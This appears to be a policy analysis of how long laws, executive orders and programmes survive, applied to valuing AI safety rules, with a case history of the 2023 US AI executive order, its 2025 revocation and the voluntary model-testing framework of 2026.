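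Case histories from Congress also show that failed proposals often pass later in a weaker form. Freitas-Groff found a similar result for taxes. He suspects this happens where legislators can compromise, which they can do more easily on a tax rate than on abolishing the death penalty. For taxes and congressional legislation, he says, a vote might have no lasting effect on whether some version of the policy, possibly a weaker one, passes. Gill and colleagues found weaker evidence that proposals are scaled back after a defeat. Municipalities that lost a land-preservation vote asked for about 40% less money per head the next time, relative to those that had won, but the difference was smaller and less certain when the first vote was close.

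The hypothetical incident-reporting rule leads to two repairs a year, or forty over twenty years. If legislators had rejected it, they might have passed a weaker version three years later that led to 1.5 repairs a year, or 25.5 over the remaining seventeen years. In that case, passing the strong version now adds 14.5 repairs. Treating the two versions as different rules would raise that estimate to forty, while treating them as the same rule would lower it to six, the number of repairs in the first three years.

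Findings from close votes may not apply to decisive ones. According to *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), narrowly approved school-spending referendums raise local house prices, but the size and even the direction of the effect may differ where the result was decisive. Freitas-Groff expects a modest difference for the persistence of policies. In his simulations, the effect of passing a proposal is about 25% smaller after 100 years if it had more than 55% support, because such proposals are more likely to pass eventually anyway. That would reduce a 40-point effect to about 30 points.

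### How far the result carries over to AI rules

AI rules differ from the policies in the sample in several ways, and most of the differences point towards a shorter effect.

Freitas-Groff argues that a referendum result lasts because the vote comes near a peak of interest and the subject then fades from view. Attention to AI is high and still rising, so an AI rule adopted today may come well before the peak. Its opponents would then have more reason to attack it in five years than they have now, and if it had failed, its supporters would have more reason to revive it. Both possibilities reduce the extra years in force gained by adopting the rule today.

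But a particular AI rule may get little attention even while AI in general gets a lot. A duty to file incident reports within fifteen days, for example, might last for decades if nobody singles it out, though a broad measure that repealed many AI rules at once could still remove it. Salience also made only a moderate difference among the referendums, so if AI rules followed the same pattern, attention would shorten the effect, but not from decades to months.

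Legislators can easily water down most AI rules by raising the threshold of computing power at which a duty applies, exempting smaller companies, lowering fines or extending deadlines. AI statutes are therefore probably more like taxes and congressional bills than yes-or-no ballot questions, and a defeated AI bill has a good chance of returning in a milder form. This seems a more serious problem than salience for applying the findings to AI policy, since Freitas-Groff's own evidence suggests that the effect could largely disappear for negotiable policies.

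Executive instruments are also a poor match for Freitas-Groff's samples, which consist of referendums and legislation that a president cannot cancel alone. He guesses that federal regulations would show a broadly similar pattern, with a greater chance that a weaker version arrives later. He also points to research that found an even lower rate of repeal for executive orders, though repeal records cannot show whether another president would have issued the same order.

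Technology may also make an AI rule obsolete while it remains on the books. When Freitas-Groff dropped the policies in his data that had arguably lost their purpose, the estimated effect grew, because legislators often delete such policies. He thinks obsolescence may limit the value of policy work more than repeal does, since policies are so persistent.

### The argument over cost-effectiveness estimates

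Charity evaluators often assume that a policy win adds about five years to a policy's time in force. Freitas-Groff wrote that his results suggest this is too low by more than a factor of ten. A reader of his summary objected that evaluators choose the yearly benefit and the number of years together, and may have picked a short period to allow for obsolescence or substitute policies. Extending the period to a century with the same yearly benefit would then count benefits that the evaluator had left out on purpose. The reader added that a model should ideally let the effect decay over time instead of holding it constant and then dropping it to zero.

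Freitas-Groff agreed that the two quantities are linked but didn't think the link changed much for most issues. He could see using 50 to 100 years instead of the 150 that his results seem to suggest, but still considered 5 to 10 years an order of magnitude too low. He gave little argument for adjusting by that amount, and the reader asked why halving the figure would be enough. Freitas-Groff had already said that somebody who expects AI to upend everything might need to base the time horizon on that expectation instead.

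The objection matters a lot for AI rules. If a rule's yearly benefit halves every five years, even an effect that never fades is worth only 7.2 times the first year's benefit. An effect with a half-life of 50 years is worth about 6.6 times that benefit, and bringing the rule forward by five years is worth 3.6 times. The close-vote result would then multiply the estimate by 1.8, compared with about 30 if the benefit stayed constant and the effect added 148 years.

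## How long executive orders, statutes and programmes have lasted

Freitas-Groff's samples of close votes leave out executive orders, and his evidence on legislation is thin. Political scientists have kept much longer records of both, which follow orders, laws and programmes from adoption until they are revoked, repealed or amended. Researchers can use these records to estimate the hazard rate λ, but the records give no estimate of μ, the annual chance that a missing rule comes into force.

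### Most executive orders are never revoked

In *Executive action that lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky (2024) tracked the nearly 6,500 orders that US presidents issued between 1937 and January 2021. About 75% of them have never been revoked. An order has an 11% chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term, so the 2023 AI order, which lasted under fifteen months, is in a small minority.

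*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on when presidents change existing executive orders, covers 2,951 orders between 1955 and 2013, excluding ceremonial ones such as those that create medals. Presidents revoked 32.9% of these and substantively amended 11.2%. The share revoked is higher than in Lowande and Poznansky's data partly because the manuscript also counts an order as revoked if a later one replaced it completely. The average chance of revocation in a given year was 1.1%.

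If the annual risk were constant, 1.1% a year would mean a half-life of about 63 years. An 11% chance over a four-year term is about 2.9% a year, which would mean a half-life of 24 years. The samples and definitions differ, but we would expect a gap in this direction if orders are most at risk under the next administration or two and then mostly left alone. Both half-lives measure how long an order survives without interruption, not how long its effect lasts.

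An order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 distorts all figures on the revocation of executive orders. It revoked over 360 earlier orders, which the White House called "obsolete or inactive". Lowande and Poznansky put these at about 23% of all the revocations in the data that earlier research used. Without them, the share of orders ever revoked would fall from about 24% to 19%.

Dropping the 1986 revocations doesn't give a clean base rate, though. Those orders had stopped having any effect at various unrecorded dates before 1986, so treating 1986 as their end date overstates how long they lasted. Many other orders probably have no effect either, but count as survivors because no president has revoked them. On the other hand, a funder worried about hostile successors has no reason to count the removal of defunct orders as political risk. The 360 revocations were also a single decision, so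 they provide far less information than 360 separate ones would.

Lowande and Poznansky look only at the next full term, which avoids much of the problem because housekeeping tends to come decades later. Their 11% is the best available single estimate of the political risk to a typical order.

### Which orders presidents revoke

Typical orders may be a poor guide to contested ones. In the earlier example of election risk, a president from a new party had an 80% chance of revoking an order. Lowande and Poznansky estimate that an opposing successor raises the chance of revocation by only about 4.5 percentage points. If the president's party changes about half the time, that implies a chance of roughly 13% after a change and 9% without one.

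Most orders deal with things like land, pay and the duties of officials, and a new president gains little by attacking them. New presidents do revoke a few. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Donald Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office. An AI order that the other party has campaigned against belongs with those few, so its risk is well above 13%, though these studies can't establish by how much.

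*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) was the first systematic attempt to explain which executive orders last. It applied survival analysis to revocations between 1937 and 2013. At each date, this method compares the orders being revoked with all those still in force, and estimates how much each feature of an order or of the political climate multiplies the risk of revocation. Orders lasted longer if they rested on statutory authority, dealt with foreign policy, or came from a president who faced an opposing Congress. They were more likely to be revoked when the sitting president was ideologically far from the one who had signed them.

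Orders issued under an opposing Congress tend to last longer, although one might expect the conflict to make them fragile. Thrower, in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, attributes this to higher quality and broader consensus. A president who fears retaliation from Congress has reason to write a more moderate order, which gives a successor less to object to. Lowande and Poznansky similarly found that orders issued while the president's party controlled Congress were about 3 percentage points more likely to be revoked in the next term.

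These results depend heavily on which variables the model includes. Lowande and Poznansky rechecked Thrower's data and found 65 orders coded as revoked by the wrong president, along with some missing revocations. Correcting these errors changed little, but changing the other variables in the model could make the estimated effect of each main political variable positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust. Lowande and Poznansky suspect the results vary partly because one order often revokes several others, while the model treats each revocation as an independent event.

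The same caution applies to *Between Two Fires*, which estimates that the odds of revocation are 86% lower when the president faces an opposing Congress than under unified government, and 83% lower when the president's disapproval rating is 46% instead of 28%. Its model adjusts for each sitting president separately, and this kind of adjustment was among those that changed the results in Lowande and Poznansky's checks. It is plausible that weak presidents revoke less, because they have more to lose from a fight, but the true effects could be much larger or smaller than estimated.

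An order's survival also depends on what it does. Lowande and Poznansky separated orders that release, move, alter or designate government property or staff from all other orders. The first group includes orders that sell land, declassify records or set aside part of Nevada for target practice, and their results are hard to undo. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the rest. The first group made up a majority of all orders until the early 1950s, but since Reagan it has made up about one in five. An AI order that tells agencies to write guidance or form a task force belongs to the group that is revoked more often, while one that builds a computing centre on federal land would belong to the first group. The revocation rates differ by only nine percentage points, so this is a modest reason to prefer one design over another.

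### When an order strengthens its own supporters

An order can also survive because it changes who has power by the time an opponent takes office. Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, contrasts two policies that presidents adopted without Congress. The Mexico City policy bars US funding for foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. Reagan introduced it, and from Clinton to Biden, every president who took over from the other party reversed his predecessor's position on it. The second policy came from Obama's Justice Department, which told prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis businesses that were legal under state law. Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, rescinded those instructions in January 2018, but two years later there was no clear evidence that federal enforcement had resumed.

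Foster explains this with a two-stage model. Policy is a point on a line, with the status quo at zero. A left-leaning group and a right-leaning group spend their budgets lobbying politicians to move towards their side. In stage one, a left-leaning president faces a right-leaning Congress. If the left-leaning group is strong enough, it can get Congress to pass a law. Otherwise it has to settle for an executive order, which can move policy only a limited distance. In stage two, the right controls both branches and can choose any policy, though both groups still lobby it.

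The policy from stage one also changes the budgets for stage two. In simplified form,

group's budget = α + β × (how far policy has moved in the group's favour)

Here α is the group's initial strength, and β is the strength of the feedback from policy to power. If policy moves against a group, its budget shrinks.

Foster illustrates the model with a Congress that wants policy at +1, an order that can move policy no further left than −0.5, and a right-leaning group with a budget of 2. Suppose the left-leaning group has a budget of 3. Its advantage of 1 pulls Congress from +1 to the status quo of 0, so no law passes and the president moves policy to −0.5 by order. In stage two, the new president and Congress both want +1. If β is zero, the same lobbying pulls them to 0 and they undo the order completely. If β is 1, the order has raised the left-leaning group's budget to 3.5 and cut its opponent's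 to 1.5. The advantage is now 2, which pulls the new government to −1, further left than the order.

In this example the order persists if β is greater than 0.5. A weaker group with a starting budget of 2 would need more help, with β above 1.5. Foster's test of persistence is demanding, because a policy must end up further left in stage two than in stage one. The model counts an order that a successor cuts back by a third as a failure, though a funder might consider it a good result.

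For the loop to work, the order has to shift resources before the opponents arrive, and the shift has to be large compared with the group's initial weakness. The order also has to help supporters more than it provokes opponents. In Foster's model, an order with negative feedback never persists. The cannabis policy met these conditions because it allowed a new industry to earn money, which gave the industry both a reason and the means to defend the policy. But this is a single case that Foster chose to illustrate the model, and public opinion might have restrained Sessions anyway.

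Most AI safety rules seem unlikely to create groups that would defend them against repeal. A duty to report incidents imposes costs on companies that can lobby against it, while its benefits are spread across people who will never know which accidents they avoided. A rule requiring outside audits would be more likely to gain defenders, because it would create auditing firms whose income depended on it.

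In the model, statutes always persist and orders often don't, even though neither has legal protection from reversal. Statutes last because only strong groups can get them passed, and strong groups can also defend them. Foster accepts that statutes may also be legally harder to reverse. But if statutes last longer partly because their supporters are stronger, persuading a weak coalition to seek a statute instead of an order would add less durability than a comparison of existing statutes and orders suggests.

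### Agencies, programmes and landmark laws

The best evidence on how risk changes with age comes from government agencies. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) analysed US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that an agency's risk of termination rises for about the first five years and then falls.

The risk of closure could fall later because fragile agencies close first and leave the durable ones, but that can't explain why the risk rises initially. The risk to at least some individual agencies must therefore change with age, which bears on the earlier question of why old rules look safer. The risk may rise at first because opponents need to win an election, and perhaps to see an agency fail at something, before they can close it. A funder who judged a new AI office safe after two quiet years would be doing so just before the period when it is most likely to be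 closed.

Federal programmes also seem to be most vulnerable when young. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) challenged the common view that they never end. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised its finding as a 4 to 5% chance per year of "mutating or dying" during the first decade, which compounds to between 34% and 40% over ten years. Patashnik said people believe programmes are immortal because they think of survivors such as Social Security and forget the ones that disappeared.

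The risk depends heavily on elections. Good Authority's *the policy consequences of the 2010 election*, a political science blog post, reports results from the study's 2,059 domestic programmes, all enacted between 1971 and 2003. If the party that enacted a programme loses 10% of its seats in Congress, the chance that Congress ends the programme doubles. If the party gains 10%, the chance falls by 80%. A programme with a 2% annual risk would face 4% after the loss and 0.4% after the gain. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* adds that terminations spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration.

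The rate for these programmes, which Congress created, is higher than the 1.1% annual chance that an executive order is revoked. But the two rates measure different events, so comparing them doesn't show which form is safer, or contradict the usual view that statutes last longer than executive orders. The programme rate includes restructuring as well as termination. Also, a programme that runs out of money visibly stops, whereas an obsolete order can stay on the books for decades.

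Outright repeal of a major statute is rare. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015) counts 89 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Calculating a hazard rate would also require the number of landmark laws in force.

LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), the researchers' own summary, reports that repeals cluster when the majority party is ideologically united and has returned to power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did after the 1994 election. Their survival analysis also found that repeal becomes more likely as voters replace the coalition that passed a law, and less likely when the House and Senate are ideologically far apart. Even a determined majority can fail to repeal a law. Between 2013 and 2016, Republicans in the House and Senate held more than fifty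 votes on repealing the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, but it survived.

Divided power protects existing policy in several of these records. Congress closes fewer agencies under divided government and repeals fewer laws when its chambers disagree, and presidents seem to be deterred from revoking orders when the other party controls Congress. An AI rule could therefore survive several closely divided Congresses and still be in danger at the first united one, so a few years without repeal are weak evidence that it is secure.

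In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how long significant laws last before Congress amends them. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were amended sooner than those written by strong, unified coalitions. Their later project found that laws passed under divided government were also amended sooner.

This appears to conflict with Thrower's finding that orders last longer if a president issued them while facing an opposing Congress, but the two studies measure different things. An amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. If a compromise leaves both parties dissatisfied, both have a reason to revise it, though that doesn't give either the votes to abolish it. A funder who seeks support from both parties may therefore lower the risk of repeal while raising the risk of dilution. That is a real drawback for AI rules, because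 so much depends on their thresholds and exemptions.

The United States can join an international agreement as a treaty, which needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, or as a congressional-executive agreement, which needs ordinary majorities in both chambers. Lowande and Poznansky cite Nyarko (2019) for the view that treaties are more durable. However, governments choose the form and may reserve treaties for the commitments they most expect to keep. As with Foster's strong and weak groups, this means that making a particular agreement a treaty might extend its life by less than the durability of existing treaties suggests.

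### Years on the books and years of effect

All these studies date the end of a rule from a formal act, but the rule's effect can last much longer. In 2015, Obama ordered police forces to return certain surplus military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles, bayonets and grenade launchers. Within six months, every agency that held the equipment had removed it from its inventory, and the Defense Department destroyed most of it. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but according to Lowande and Poznansky this had no practical effect on the distribution of equipment. In a survival study, the order counts as having failed after two years. The opposite error occurs with the orders that Reagan revoked in 1986, which counted as surviving long after they had stopped having any effect.

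Repeal risk can also reduce a rule's effect while the rule is still in force. Maltzman and Shipan argue that people who expect a law to be rescinded or revised will avoid investing in compliance. Suppose the next election is four years away, and companies covered by the hypothetical incident-reporting rule put off building proper reporting systems until after it. If the rule leads to one repair a year instead of two until then, it will lead to 36 repairs instead of 40, even if it survives for its full twenty years. In the formula for a grant's value, repeal risk therefore lowers b(t), the risk the rule removes each year, as well as the chance that the rule stays in force.

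The largest gap in the record is that none of these studies shows what would have happened to the same proposals if they had failed. A study of the close referendums that tracked only whether the measures that passed survived would have missed nearly two thirds of the lost effect.

The studies leave out the chance that some government would have issued the same order later or would restore it after revocation, and this can matter more than everything they measure. The next-term figure for executive orders implies a revocation hazard of 2.9% a year. At that rate, issuing an order adds about 34 years in force if nobody else would ever have issued it and nobody would reinstate it. If some government would issue or restore it at a rate of 0.1 a year, the gain falls to 1/(0.029 + 0.1), or 7.8 years. Halving the risk of revocation would then add less than one year.

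## The revocation and partial revival of the 2023 US executive order on AI

Part of Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's order on AI, came back after it was revoked, and some of the work it started had never depended on it. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. About sixteen months after that, Trump signed an order under which the government can examine some of the most capable AI models before their developers release them.

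The order's early revocation isn't surprising in hindsight. Biden signed it fifteen months before the presidency could change parties. A typical order has roughly a 13% chance of being revoked after such a change, but the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal this one. From then on, the chance of revocation was close to the chance that Trump would win.

### What the order required of developers

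The order's official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), is 36 pages long and covers workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy as well as safety. Its strongest safety measure was a reporting requirement for developers of the largest models. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the requirement.

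Companies had to tell the government about any training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from attackers. They also had to report who held a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), how they secured those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. It is hard to know before training whether a model will fit that definition, so until Commerce set other conditions, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report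 the clusters' locations and computing power.

The order created no licensing requirement, so a company that filed its reports could still train and release any model. It gave officials test results but no access to the model. The order's effect on safety therefore depended on what officials did with the reports, for example, whether they warned a developer about a weakness or asked Congress for stronger powers.

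The reporting duty was also in force for less time than the order, lasting 358 days if Commerce took the full 90 days. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a regulation proposed by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have given the duty a firmer legal basis. The entry of the same title (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes quarterly notifications from companies above the thresholds and shows that the rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024. The Bureau did not finalize it before Trump revoked the order.

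A final regulation would have been harder to repeal than the order. But the Commerce Department took more than ten months after the order to propose one, and the order was signed too late in the president's term to leave time to finish the regulation.

### What ended and what survived

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. Agencies had already acted on Biden's instructions, and revoking the order didn't automatically cancel everything they had done under it. Trump dealt with those actions three days later in Executive Order 14179.

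Section 5 of that order (Federal Register, 2025) required presidential advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and identify actions that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant whatever exemptions they could until they had finished. Actions that the advisers did not identify as conflicting stayed in place.

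The order also gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise memoranda M-24-10, which governed how federal agencies use AI, and M-24-18, which governed how they buy it.

| Component | Legal basis | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report on the largest models | Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended | 20 January 2025 |
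| M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | Executive Order 14110 and the AI in Government Act of 2020 | Replaced by M-25-21 | 3 April 2025 |
| M-24-18, on agencies' purchases of AI | Executive Order 14110 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 | Replaced by M-25-22 | 3 April 2025 |
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | A 2020 statute, before the order | Kept, with a revision planned | Published January 2023; revision announced July 2025 |
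| NIST's companion guide for generative AI | Executive Order 14110 | Kept after the revocation | Published July 2024 |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department's own authority, through NIST | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 |

The reporting duty was the only component in the table that ended outright, and also the only one that placed a legal duty on AI developers. A funder who cares about what developers do would therefore greatly overestimate the order's durability by counting each row equally.

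The replacement memoranda on federal agencies keep much of the earlier policy. M-25-21 still requires agencies to have chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI uses, and test their riskiest systems before deploying them. It merges the earlier categories of uses that affect safety and uses that affect people's rights into a single "high-impact" category.

The statutes behind these components help explain the different outcomes. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, so Trump's officials could rewrite the guidance but couldn't leave agencies without any. The Defense Production Act allows a president to collect information from companies but doesn't require it. When an order is backed by a statute, a funder should therefore ask whether the statute requires the government to act or only allows it to.

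NIST's frameworks are voluntary guides, so Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not end any duty to follow them. The AI Risk Management Framework also predates the order, which mentions it as a step already taken. Companies that had built their procedures around the guides could keep using them after the revocation. The framework's content was less secure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

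The AI Safety Institute's survival is harder to explain by its legal basis. The Commerce Department announced it two days after Biden signed the order, as a body within NIST that would test advanced models. It had no statute of its own, so the department could have closed it easily. Instead, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and focused it on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It remained the industry's contact for voluntary testing. The institute presumably survived because the new administration found it useful, which a funder could not have predicted from its legal basis.

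### How the June 2026 order came about

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that appeared able to find security flaws in the world's software. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms. Anthropic let only a small group of trusted partners use the model. Plans for a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity followed.

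Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, telling reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a version without a ceremony on 2 June, as Executive Order 14409. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline would have given the government 90 days to assess a model, while the final order allows 30. O'Brien found it unclear how much the final text differed from the one Trump had turned down in May, so the shorter period may not be what persuaded him to sign.

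Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government networks and to form a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models.

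Developers can ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. News reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release, but a model may reach banks or infrastructure companies well before the public, and under the order's text the government's review should come before both releases.

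### How the two orders compare

| Term | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Mandatory reports | Voluntary access; no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits |
| Models covered | Initially, those above a published threshold of computing power | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting others |
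| Risks named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |

The 2026 order is legally much weaker because a developer can decline to take part without breaking it. But a developer that does take part gives the government more than the 2023 order required. Officials with the model can run their own tests instead of reading the company's results and relying on it to have looked for the right problems. It is uncertain whether 30 days is long enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss risks if the time is too short, the criteria are too narrow or major developers stay out.

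The new threshold is based on capability rather than computing power, so it still covers dangerous models that need little computing. But a company can calculate how much computing power it will use before training starts, while it can learn a model's capabilities only by building and testing it. The threshold in the 2026 order is also secret, so a company may have to ask the government whether the framework covers its model.

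Strictly speaking, the reporting duty has not returned, since the 2026 order does not require developers to report their training plans or test results to the federal government. The broader practice of letting the government assess powerful models before release has returned, but it is now voluntary and covers a narrower set of risks. This resembles the failed proposals in Freitas-Groff's work that later passed in a weaker form. A researcher estimating the rate of reinstatement would have to decide whether this counts as a reinstatement, which depends on whether the grant was meant to produce a legal duty or to give the government knowledge of new models.

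The closest precedent for the 2026 framework comes from a part of the earlier system that Trump never abolished, rather than from Biden's order. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give NIST's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, like the 2026 framework. According to the Congressional Research Service, they didn't cover every frontier developer or require the government to publish its test results.

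### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

The administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. Policymakers had expected to see it, because the order made the benchmark for cyber capability classified but not the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* cites an official who confirmed that the framework was finished, but quotes no details from them about its contents. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

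Sources who knew the framework's contents described some of them to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and fewer employees would have access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

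Submitting a nearly finished model shows officials more accurately what the public will receive, but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems they find. Leaving out open models creates a larger gap. Developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so assessing open models before release is especially useful.

Companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who argued against regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the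 text or a list of participants, outsiders can't estimate how much risk the framework removes each year, which is b(t) in the formula for a grant's value.

Participation may be less voluntary than it sounds, because a developer deciding whether to submit its next model will know that officials have other ways to stop a release. In June, the same month as the order, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. According to Forlini, it then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before allowing them back. It also worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 in July.

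On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on further safety measures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, a frontier developer should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor should check them too, and a committee of the board should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

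The accord covers biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks, so it restores some of the breadth of the 2023 order. It also asks for outside audits, which the 2023 reporting duty did not. But it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

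The executive order that Trump signed the same day replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). It has no bearing on testing. Anyone counting new AI orders to measure government action would have to leave it out.

Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had begun work under a 120-day timetable and had told AI labs to report incidents. Companies might comply with such a demand, but it gives them much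 less legal certainty than a statute that defines an incident and sets a reporting deadline.

### Why testing came back

Testing may have returned because earlier work had made it possible, or Mythos might have prompted it even without that work. The 2023 order and the research behind it deserve credit for the revival only if it depended on them.

The timing suggests that Mythos prompted the new order. Trump went more than a year without creating a formal system for testing models before release, then signed an order creating one within two months of Anthropic's announcement. The order also concentrates on cyberattacks, the danger Mythos had drawn attention to, and leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, which were prominent in 2023. Officials who had only been waiting for a chance to restore the old system would probably have kept more of it.

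The administration still had not warmed to AI regulation in general. It had issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and the June order opens by attacking the "bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that officials contrasted their cooperation with industry with Biden's "top-down approach". Officials who disliked the earlier policy this much needed a strong reason to adopt anything like it, and the new cyber capabilities were that reason.

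In June the government used export controls against two specific models, before the new framework existed and without relying on the 2023 order, which Trump had revoked. This is further evidence that it would probably have found some way to examine such models even if no earlier president had tried.

The case for earlier work rests on similarities between the two systems. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble tasks from 2023. For example, Biden's order told the defence and homeland security departments to run pilot projects that used AI to find and fix software flaws in government systems, and Trump's order set up the clearinghouse to coordinate similar work with industry. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, went further and accused the administration of belatedly redoing what it had dismantled. His remark is evidence that the two policies look alike,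 but not that officials copied the earlier one.

The later orders show little sign of reusing the 2023 order's text. The 2023 and 2026 sections on frontier models have different triggers, lead agencies and legal effects, and the 2026 order drops the term "dual-use foundation model". Trump's January 2025 order defines AI exactly as Biden's did, but both took the definition from a statute. The shared idea of using AI to find software flaws is also weak evidence of reuse, because two governments facing the same problem would be likely to think of it independently.

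The evidence on methods is stronger. Biden's order called for a national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, which required the NSA's AI Security Center to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The 2026 order also relies on a classified test of cyber capabilities and makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models it covers. This resembles the memorandum's testing requirement much more closely than it resembles the 2023 order's reporting duty. But the current benchmark is secret, so outsiders can't check whether it uses the earlier tests. The NSA had also opened the centre a month before Biden signed his order, so the order didn't create it.

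The AI Safety Institute may also have made the revival easier. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had been under agreements to share models with the government for almost two years, so their lawyers and security staff had already thought about how access would work. That experience would have helped officials, who had only 60 days to design a framework. But the June order doesn't name the institute's successor, CAISI, and it gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role. There is no public evidence that CAISI's staff or tests formed the basis of the new system.

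Some form of government testing would probably have come in 2026 even without the 2023 order. Earlier work more plausibly affected how quickly officials could set up testing and how good the tests were. This could still be valuable, since a rushed and incompetent review might miss the flaws it was meant to find.

The order's estimated value depends heavily on how much earlier work contributed to the 2026 framework. For a rough calculation, suppose that a year of the 2023 reporting duty reduced risk by one unit, that nobody else would have imposed the duty, and that the framework lasts five years and reduces risk by 0.6 units a year. The duty lasted 358 days, so it produced about one unit. If Mythos would have led to the same framework on the same date, the order's total stays at about one. If earlier work brought the framework forward by six months without changing when it ends, that adds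 0.3 units. If there would have been no framework without the earlier work, that adds three units, for a total of about four. The events of 2026 make a total near one more likely than a total near four, although better tests could add something even if they arrived no sooner.

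## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

A president cannot revoke a state law the way Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, but Congress can preempt one even if the state's legislature, governor and voters still support it. An estimate of how long a state law will last therefore needs to include the risk of federal action separately from the risk of repeal by the state.

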